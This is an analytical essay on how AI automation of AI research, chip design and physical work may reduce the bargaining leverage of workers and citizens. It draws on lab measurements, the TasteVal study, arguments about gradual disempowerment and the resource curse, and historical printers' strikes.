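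Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from below 1 percent in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If the supervisors went on strike, the tasks Claude leads would go unsupervised.

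Outside evidence also suggests that labs need less human time for the same progress. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. AI assistance probably accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate is tentative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment in which people tried to make a training program run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

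### Research judgment

Experienced researchers might hope to keep their leverage because they know which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on part of this skill. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem. The experts and the AI models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

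The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, so it would typically need 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 23. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

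The test leaves out much of the work of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and gave everyone a quick, reliable way to score each attempt, which researchers at a frontier lab seldom have. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance.

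Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 AI submissions they classified. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the result doesn't show that experts are more original. The problems may reward skillful combinations of known methods more than originality.

People may still be better than AI at choosing research questions, but this is hard to test because experts disagree about which ideas are promising. Anthropic collected experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that other researchers agree with those preferences only 77 percent of the time. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

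Any lead humans have in choosing questions may not last long. People at OpenAI said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from humans, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI quotes one researcher who had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

### Agents need chips and electricity

AI agents can replace strikers only while the agents have computers to run on. A cloud company that cut off a lab's computers would stop both the lab's experiments and the agents that could replace its staff. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. OpenAI expects computing power to limit research more as other bottlenecks shrink. If so, automating research will make labs more dependent on chip workers, line crews and the communities that host data centers.

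Computing power is also easy to redirect, which weakens a refusal limited to one project. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for one kind of training on that class of models fell by 59 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. If researchers refused to work on one dangerous model, its computing power might likewise go to others.

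### Chip design

Architects first decide what a chip should do. Engineers then write a detailed description in code, check that it behaves correctly, and arrange billions of components on the silicon. AI has made the most progress in this last step. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system could place a chip's main blocks in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months. Andrew Kahng, a chip design researcher, and his colleagues later found that strong conventional software could often do as well, so the gain may have come partly from automation that already existed.

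Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2022 that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take about 10 people most of a year, but that AI could now do most of it in days. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system simplified a circuit for multiplying numbers, and Google included the change in a planned AI chip. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so they can probably now write much more of the code that describes a chip.

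Engineers are harder to replace in deciding what to build and in verification, which means checking the design before a fab makes the chip. A missed mistake can delay a project by months and cost many millions of dollars. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14 percent of custom chip projects produced a chip that worked the first time. AI may take over some verification too, because verification engineers already use mathematical proofs, and AI systems have become good at writing proofs that a computer can check.

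Even without AI, a short strike by chip designers would have little effect, because fabs can keep making existing designs. If AI finishes designs early, a strike would have to last longer to matter. AI also makes Nvidia depend somewhat less on its own engineers and more on the suppliers of design software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

### Robots on production lines and building sites

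Robots are advancing quickly, but mostly in places people have arranged for them. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* described a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The same month, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

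A 96 percent success rate is useful for packing parts, because someone can pick up a dropped part and try again, but much less useful for a long job in which every step depends on the last. If wiring a cabinet took 20 steps and a robot got each one right 96 percent of the time, it would finish without a mistake only 44 percent of the time. A building site also changes every day, with uneven floors, bad weather and other trades in the way. The toolmaker Hilti sells a robot that drills holes in ceilings from a digital plan, but a worker has to steer it from place to place, and people still hang the pipes and cables.

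Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by moving work off the site. A factory that builds prefabricated electrical rooms is more like a car plant than a construction site, so robots will probably replace some electricians there first. Fabs are already highly automated, but their technicians repair complicated machines in cramped spaces, which is hard for a robot. Construction and factory workers will probably keep their leverage longer than many programmers.

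### Do states and companies treat people well because they need them?

Some writers fear that AI could weaken almost everyone, not only the workers it replaces first. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, and also without trying, because companies need workers and customers. In the US, pay for labor equals about 60 percent of economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent.

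If AI does most of the work, people could lose power without any AI system seizing it. Wages would shrink, leaving consumers with less to spend, and unions would lose leverage because employers would have an alternative. A state that gets most of its revenue by taxing AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push reluctant companies and governments to rely on AI, since those that kept people in charge would fall behind. Rich AI companies could also spend money to shape laws and public opinion in their favor.

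Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. Rulers who live off oil revenue can neglect schools and ignore taxpayers, a problem economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive to stop investing in people. Piven's theory is about power that people have but don't use, while both of these arguments are about what happens when nobody depends on people any longer.

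The evidence from oil states is mixed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil and mineral wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Another political scientist, Michael Ross, finds that oil has made dictatorships more durable since about 1980. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gets rich without its citizens' work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army, and advanced AI might do much of that work.

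### Votes, new bottlenecks and vetoes

People who don't work can still have political power. Retired people can't strike, but democracies spend heavily on their pensions because they vote. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and courts can enforce the rights of people who produce nothing. But votes and rights depend on officials respecting them. Today, a leader who ignores an election needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and automating their work could remove their power to refuse.

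Another objection is that automation has always created new jobs. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become bottlenecks, which supports this objection for now. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced narrow skills, while AI may learn the new jobs too. The rapid progress in experiment design makes this plausible for work on a computer, but there is less evidence for physical work.

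Landowners and local governments also have a veto that doesn't depend on their labor. A farmer can refuse to sell a field, and a county board can refuse to rezone it, no matter how capable AI becomes. But a state can override the board and sometimes force a sale. These vetoes also do little for people who own no land, except through the officials they help elect.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a financial crash or a collective refusal could interrupt that progress. The narrower claim that many workers will lose bargaining power is well supported. It is much less certain that they would also lose political power, because democratic institutions would have to fail too.

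### Who loses leverage first

The table gives a rough forecast, assuming that AI continues to improve faster at computer work than at physical work.

| Group | What automation can replace | Likely change in leverage |
|---|---|---|
| General annotators | Many judgments, through AI feedback | Already falling |
| Engineers who write routine code or fix research systems | A large and growing share | Already falling |
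| Researchers who choose problems and check results | Some experiment design, less of the choosing | May rise, then fall |
| Chip designers | Layout and routine circuits, less of the verification | Falling slowly |
| Fab technicians, electricians and line crews | Repetitive tasks in controlled spaces | Steady, or rising with demand for chips and power |
| Customers | Nothing directly, but lost wages reduce their spending | Falls if many people lose their income |
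| Host communities and governments | Nothing, since their power is legal | Steady unless a higher authority overrides them |

Engineers have the strongest reason to act early. General annotators had little leverage and have already lost much of it, while electricians can wait. Senior researchers face a harder choice, because their leverage may still be growing but could disappear quickly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration METR found keeps compounding, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

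Acting early has drawbacks too. A threat to strike gives the company another reason to automate, and colleagues may be harder to persuade before anything has gone wrong. An early deal may also protect the workers without slowing the technology. In 1974 New York's printers gave up their power to block automated typesetting at the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* in return for lifetime job guarantees. London's newspaper printers held out longer and fared far worse. In 1986 about 5,500 of them went on strike against Rupert Murdoch's newspapers, which fired them and printed at a new plant without them.

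Engineers who want to limit what AI companies build need a promise that lasts after those companies stop needing them. A voluntary pledge is a poor choice because the company can drop it, as Google's staff learned when Alphabet abandoned its promise on AI weapons. A contract is better if it runs for years and a court will enforce it. A law can protect people who have no leverage left, but it usually takes longer to win, so engineers who want one have even more reason to start while their employers still need them.
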